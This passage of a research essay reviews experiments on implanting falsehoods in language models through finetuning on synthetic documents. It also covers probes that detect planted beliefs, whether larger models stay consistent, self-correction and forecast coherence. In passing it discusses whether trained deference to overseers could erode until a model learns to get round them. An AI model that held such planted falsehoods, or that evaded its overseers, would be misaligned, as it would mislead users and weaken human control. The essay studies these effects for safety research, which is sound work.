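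Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which falsehoods finetuning would successfully implant. Before finetuning, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test. On most of their measures of implantation, this probability accounted for close to 60 per cent of the variation among the 24 facts. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted much less.

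The probes gave similar results. A standard probe, fitted to 200 statements of general knowledge, classified most planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except in the most egregious cases. But prompting alone could produce the same result, so the researchers devised a stricter test. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and added 20 topics they had left alone. Then they fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. This method should find any simple feature that planted falsehoods share and true statements lack. It identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

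A statement can carry such a mark without the model disbelieving it. The stricter probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe also relied on a feature that responds to "what if" scenarios, which seems closer to disbelief. The gravity model's behaviour is better evidence than the probe result that the model hadn't fully accepted the law.

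Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief with a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words it points towards. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original Qwen3-8B model processed a false claim, and rare after finetuning on that claim. They still appeared when the finetuned model processed other falsehoods, so finetuning hadn't simply disabled its ability to detect them.

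They also trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared between two markers in its instructions. After training on 10,000 false facts, it answered simple questions as though a new false claim were true, without attributing the claim to its instructions, 86 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. It did about as well as before on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The marked text is rather like one of Cyc's microtheories, since the falsehood holds only there. However, these beliefs gave way under argument more easily than those from ordinary finetuning.

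### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

If Yudkowsky is right, planting a falsehood in a model should tend to change its related beliefs. An experimenter who published the results online tested this by finetuning two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on falsehoods. These were that baking a cake requires steps such as adding frozen butter to the batter, that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the answer to a sum depends on where you do it. A probe assigned each statement a probability of being true before and after finetuning. The table shows the average change for the falsehood itself and for 20 related statements that it should make more likely.

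| Falsehood | Itself, smaller model | Related, smaller model | Itself, larger model | Related, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Sums vary by place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, all three falsehoods spread to related beliefs. In the larger model, only the falsehood about sums did, and the cake falsehood stayed almost entirely isolated. Two models and 60 related statements are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller model's greater spread was partly indiscriminate, since its unrelated beliefs changed too. The falsehoods also made the related statements more likely without entailing them, so a model that didn't change its belief in those statements was not strictly inconsistent.

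The falsehoods seem to have done some general damage. In the larger model, the average gap between the probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67 after training on the three falsehoods, and didn't fall after training on neutral dialogues. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that finetuning on a single falsehood impaired a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. This looks like Yudkowsky's man with the dragon, who protected one belief by spoiling his standards for the rest. But training on genuine mathematics narrowed the gap to 0.75, almost as much as the falsehoods did on average, so some of the damage may come from training heavily on any unusual text, true or false.

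*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that finetuned beliefs spread less than Slocum and colleagues found. Finetuning on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its sentiment on tangential ones or its behaviour in later tasks. The two results may be compatible, because a belief about baking directly affects a recipe, which has to give an oven temperature, while a more negative view of the gig economy needn't change how anyone does a particular task.

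### Whether larger models are more consistent

Planted falsehoods are a special case. A broader prediction is that more capable models will have fewer inconsistencies of any kind, but the evidence for this varies widely by type of inconsistency.

The result that best supports the prediction concerns learning from evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave models texts in which a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and measured the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". They then added a remark, such as that the speaker prefers social observers, and measured again. By Bayes's theorem, if a model treats the remark as twice as likely to come from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of Shakespeare, the odds of Austen against Shakespeare should double.

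Across five families of models, the changes matched the theorem better in larger models. The correlation between actual and correct changes was 0.66 in a Llama 3 model with about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 in one with 8 billion. But the changes were too small in all the models, which the correlation doesn't measure, because a model whose every change was half the right size would still have a correlation of 1. Evidence that should double the odds typically multiplied them by about 1.4 in the larger Llama model and about 1.3 in the smaller one. The largest model in the study had fewer than 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues also don't know whether the probability of a phrase is a good measure of the credence that would guide a model's actions.

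Rewording a question should not change the answer either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and finds that the larger ones contradict themselves less often across paraphrases. Long reasoning also helps, but considerable instability remains. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) finds that the strongest models it covers still change their answers in response to surrounding text that should not matter.

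Tests of logical relations are less encouraging. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), larger models in three families often did worse than smaller ones on forward implication and on transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C). Models in all families also scored poorly on consistency between a claim and its negation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no consistent relation between model size and belief stability across 12 models.

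Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, but by incoherence they mean variability of error, not logical contradiction. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which stays the same each time, and variance, which changes. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model's error is 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large model's is 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. The large model has less bias and less variance, yet its error-incoherence is 60 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small model.

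In the Qwen 3 family, error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts, fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. This measure has little to do with whether a model's beliefs could all be true. For example, a model that used the inverse cube law in every physics problem and rejected it in every critique would contradict itself, but its error-incoherence on the physics problems would be zero because it would make the same errors each time.

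Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that larger models can still contradict themselves because developers usually train and test a model on one output at a time, and two conflicting answers may each look acceptable alone. Training that checks outputs against correct answers will reduce contradictions indirectly, because at least one of two contradictory answers is false. But when no correct answer is available, such training doesn't penalise the conflict. Pres and colleagues propose rewarding consistency between answers directly. If they are right, how consistent future models become will depend on what developers train for as well as on how capable the models are.

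### What this means for the flat Earth

The egregious falsehoods were brittle, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of physics and astronomy, while a false claim about a golfer's career decision conflicts with very little, and the claim about the golfer was easier to plant. On their argument, the difference comes from how many other beliefs each falsehood is connected to, but repetition could also explain it. The correct law of gravity appears many thousands of times in a model's training data, so it may take more text to outweigh. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing falsehoods that the original model assigns equally low probability but that differ in how much else depends on them. For example, a wrong date for a famous battle contradicts a great many documents but few, if any, laws of nature.

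The limited evidence on size suggests that larger models are no better at resisting falsehoods planted by finetuning. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods, two of them egregious, in models from four series with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models believed the falsehoods at least as firmly as the smaller ones, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, had some of the strongest false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning, which would make falsehoods easier to plant in more capable models. By contrast, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) finds that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models are less likely to go along with a false claim that only appears in the prompt, though Qwen 3 models show no such trend.

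Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but finetuning on them still implanted all but the egregious falsehoods almost as well as finetuning without the notice. The models apparently didn't use their ability to detect the problem during training, which may be why finetuning can make a model believe a falsehood it can spot. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a mind that applies its general reasoning to its own stored beliefs, and these models often don't.

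Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that nobody has yet tested their prediction, which was that the false belief would disappear as an AI got better at thinking. Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods in finished models of different sizes, but didn't then make any of those models better at thinking. The parameters stayed fixed afterward, so even if the gravity model detected its contradiction in one conversation, it would begin the next with the same two beliefs. Much more capable models than GPT-4.1 have also appeared since. The experiments do show that a false belief can coexist with broad competence, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded this for models like ChatGPT.

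### Falsehoods and unwanted goals

Yudkowsky and Soares compared a restraint on a machine's behaviour to a belief that the Earth is flat. The experiments on planted falsehoods can't show whether such restraints weaken over time, because evidence about the world can correct a false belief but not a goal. Trained-in deference might last even if every planted falsehood disappeared within a week. It might also fade even if the falsehoods proved permanent, because training for some other goal could reward getting round the overseers.

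The abstract of *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* concludes that training on stated preferences changes a model's actions more readily than training on facts. Besides the documents about farming and medicine, the researchers used conversations in which a speaker expresses liberal or conservative views. The effect of these conversations on the model's opinions weakened as questions moved further from politics, but it carried over to a later task that measured gender bias. The documents had no such effect on later tasks. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two kinds of training also differed in subject and format, and political views mix values with factual beliefs.

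### An experiment that would settle more

To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to track the same falsehoods in increasingly capable models as they keep learning. They could take several sizes of one model and plant the same falsehoods in each until all the models believed them equally firmly. Then they would train each model further on problems where the falsehoods lead to wrong answers, without stating the truth. If a falsehood were about the law of gravity, these might be problems about satellites and tides. They would repeat the tests of belief depth at intervals during this training.

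Further training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, so some falsehoods would fade even without being corrected. To measure this forgetting, the researchers would need to plant unfamiliar truths in the same way. Suppose a model's rate of agreement with the falsehoods falls from 90 to 40 per cent, and with the truths from 90 to 80. Forgetting can account for about 10 points of the 50-point drop, and the other 40 would be evidence of correction.

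If this difference were larger in more capable models, and largest for falsehoods that much else depends on, Yudkowsky and Soares would have good evidence for their claim about beliefs. If large models kept answering the satellite problems correctly while still stating the inverse cube law when asked, they would have learned to work around the falsehood instead of removing it. Training a second set of models to defer to an overseer, then giving them tasks in which deferring lowers their score, would show whether restraints weaken in the same way.

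## Whether language models correct themselves after a contradiction

A model that uses an inverse cube law of gravity and also calls it false could, in principle, notice the conflict and learn from it. It would have to detect the error, locate it and correct it, the three steps described in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). The historian's reader detected the error for her by pointing out that pages 12 and 80 disagree, but she still had to find out which page was wrong and what the right date was. A model can also get outside help at any of these steps, so the amount of help it had matters when someone reports that it corrected itself.

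Most experiments on self-correction are about errors rather than contradictions, but the two are closely related. For example, a model that writes 3 + 4 = 6 but would answer 7 if asked for the sum has contradicted itself.

### Reviewing an answer without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the models got no feedback. In the other, the researchers used an answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

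| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without feedback | After reviews with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without feedback, every score fell. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

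It is especially hard to improve an accurate model through this kind of review, because there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. GPT-4 initially got 95.5 per cent of the mathematics problems right. To break even, it would have to be about 21 times (95.5/4.5) as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

The gains with the answer key are also less impressive than they look, because guessing would produce similar ones. The common-sense questions have five options, so someone who knew that a request for another review meant a wrong answer, and then guessed among the remaining options, would on average fix half of the errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 per cent to 87.9, close to the 89.7 it reached with the key, and GPT-4's from 82 to 91, which is higher than it reached.

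Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's score on mathematics problems from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent without an answer key, by asking each problem nine times and taking the most common answer. When copies of the model criticised one another's answers, with the same number of responses, the score was only 83.0 per cent. So a model's disagreements with itself contain useful information, at least when its errors are scattered and its right answers agree. But taking the most common answer doesn't find the faulty step, and it would select the wrong answer whenever the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

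A detected contradiction is more informative than a bare request for review because it proves that something is wrong, but it does not show where the error is. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that models locate their own errors better when they reason in separate steps, which lets them return to the last good step and try again. This improved on ordinary reasoning by 20 to 40 per cent with a checker that had access to the right answers, and there was still a net gain without the checker. Even a located error can be hard to fix. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four fairly small models solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems when given the error's location.

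### Models that learn to say "wait"

The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments had little training in reasoning at length. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained largely by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. DeepSeek rewarded an experimental version, R1-Zero, only for correct answers and for following a format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word such as "wait".

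The habit of writing phrases such as "wait" probably didn't begin with reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar phrases in the output of the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1-Zero. R1-Zero used them more often, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. A model can write "wait" without having found an error, so to test whether it corrects itself, researchers need errors whose position they already know.

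In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error began the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. A model that corrects the user's error has the information needed to correct its own. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of its success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. If a model corrects 80 per cent of the user's errors and 20 per cent of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75 per cent.

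The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without special training in reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 97 per cent on multi-step mathematics, so the model almost never corrected an error in its own reply that it could have corrected in the user's. This resembles Elga and Rayo's account of a fragmented mind, in which information is available for one purpose and missing for another. Here the knowledge was available for checking the user's work but mostly not for checking the model's own.

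Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, recovered from 57 per cent of the errors in its own replies without the word and 90 per cent with it. R1 recovered from 91 per cent without it. Reasoning models in general had a small blind spot or none.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In several popular collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however", presumably because people prefer to show polished work. The typical answer in collections generated by reasoning models contains dozens of these words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 answers generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

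However, planted errors make self-correction look easier than it is. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, in which case a reminder to look again would not help.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A reasoning model may reach the right answer without correcting an error in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes after someone plants a false step in a model's reasoning: the model may correct the step, carry the error through to a wrong answer, or silently bypass the error and still answer correctly.

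In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and of the smaller Qwen3-4B. They found that bypassing, in which a model gives the right answer without openly correcting its reasoning, was very common. In one case, the error led to an answer of $20 in the reasoning, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On school mathematics problems, the R1 models bypassed the error in 55 to 78 per cent of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43 per cent of these problems and in 82 per cent of a harder set.

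The models might have remembered the right answers or solved the problems again from scratch. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation by writing new problems. They tested the second by hiding the question, so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning to work from, and, in a separate test, by making it begin its answer with "Based on my thinking above". In every test, the models still gave some right answers after wrong reasoning. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied these recoveries. Strengthening it made the models better at spotting mistakes, and weakening it made them worse.

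A truth maintenance system that found the false sum would withdraw it and everything derived from it. The R1 models produced the right total but left the false sum and its consequences in their written reasoning. Anyone who reused that reasoning for another problem would carry over the mistake.

Recovery was also much rarer when the errors were the models' own. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5 per cent of the school problems. It still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9 per cent of all the problems. The other models did no better. This fits Tsui's result, and the likely reason is the same. A model's own errors often come from something it has learned incorrectly, so they are less likely than planted errors to conflict with what it has learned well.

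### Scoring contradictory forecasts

Forecasts allow a more direct test of contradictions, because two probabilities can conflict before anyone knows what will happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models separate questions about logically related events and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both P and Q.

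They score a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it, as in a Dutch book. A bookmaker with fixed prices could lose an unlimited amount, so they imagine one whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

If a model shares the commuter's credences of 0.6 that the train will be late and 0.6 that it won't, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. She loses 0.182 on whichever claim is true and gains 0.223 on the other. Her net gain is 0.041 in either case, and this is the model's score. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score for credences of 0.5 and 0.6. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because an error of that size raises the score more near certainty.

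By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the negation rule in more than half the cases. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions from news articles. For the rule about P and Q, the correlation was 0.92 on the market questions. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that followed the rule more closely tended to be less accurate.

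Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about how far a share price would move the next day, then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against each model. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that couldn't both occur, but gave 0.8167 to the two combined instead of their sum, 0.7833. The ranking of models by coherence nearly matched their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit differed about a hundredfold between the best and worst models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

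Irrelevant details in a question could increase incoherence tenfold, and naming the company or adding a news headline also increased it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more favourable, finding that most models understand which outcomes exclude or include one another. But a model may well understand such a rule and still break it when it gets related questions in separate conversations, which is how Andrews and Sarkar asked them in their main experiment.

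None of these correlations shows that consistency causes accuracy. Better models may simply be better at both, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

### Forcing forecasts to agree

Paleka and colleagues tested the causal claim by making a forecaster more consistent. Their program took a question, generated related ones, asked GPT-4o-mini about each, and replaced its forecasts with the prices at which the trader would stop. After four rounds with the negation rule, its average violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score on news questions worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Violations of some other rules increased so much that the average over all ten rose from 0.030 to 0.046. Enforcing agreement between paraphrases improved the Brier score slightly,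 to 0.175, and enforcing a rule about evidence improved it to 0.173, but the researchers saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

The accuracy argument for coherence allows this, because it guarantees only that some coherent set of credences has a better total score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and the event happens. The program changes these to about 0.67 and 0.33, which improves the total Brier score from 0.29 to 0.22. But people who asked only about the event get a worse forecast, with a score of 0.11 instead of 0.04, because the program moved the 0.8 towards the less accurate 0.5 implied by the negation.

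Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. They generated a group of related questions for each original question, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the probabilities after reading all the forecasts and the reasoning for them. They tested this model on questions that appeared after its release. The table compares it with other ways of revising the same forecasts. The middle column covers events whose probabilities should add up to 1.

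| Method | Change in such inconsistency | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −86% | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −42% | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −100% | −2.8% |
| Language model without the special training | −100% | +4.0% |

The last two methods removed every inconsistency that the researchers measured, but one made the forecasts more accurate and the other less. The most accurate method left some inconsistency. These results support the claim that removing a contradiction doesn't by itself make beliefs more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in accuracy shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. The benefit came mainly from information about which forecast deserved more trust, which was also Joshua's reason to keep his credence in heads.

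Yuan and colleagues' model acquired this judgement with help from training that rewarded accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts made a model more consistent by Paleka and colleagues' measure, even though the reward didn't include consistency.

### Whether the correction reaches the belief

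Few of these experiments test whether a model repairs a false belief. When researchers plant 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning, the model already has the right belief about the sum, so it can recover without changing what it believes. The forecasting programs adjust probabilities after the model has produced them. As with the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted, a correction in one conversation wouldn't carry over to the next.

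Further training could make a correction permanent, but better answers afterwards wouldn't prove that a particular belief had changed. More than 98 per cent of the examples Tsui used to train Llama 3.1 8B had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model became much better at recovering from mathematical errors. It had apparently learned to check its work, and its knowledge of arithmetic may have stayed the same. To test whether a model had corrected a belief, researchers would have to start with a false belief, let the model find the contradiction, train it on its own correction, and then ask new questions that depend on that belief without mentioning it.

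Researchers would also need to test stronger models. Most commercial models don't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply, so tests with planted errors rely mainly on open models, although Tsui found a blind spot of 41 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Logical inductors reduce the influence of whatever method produced a mistake. Nobody has shown that a language model does the same after detecting a contradiction in its own output, and the low recovery rates on natural errors suggest that the models in these tests seldom detect one.
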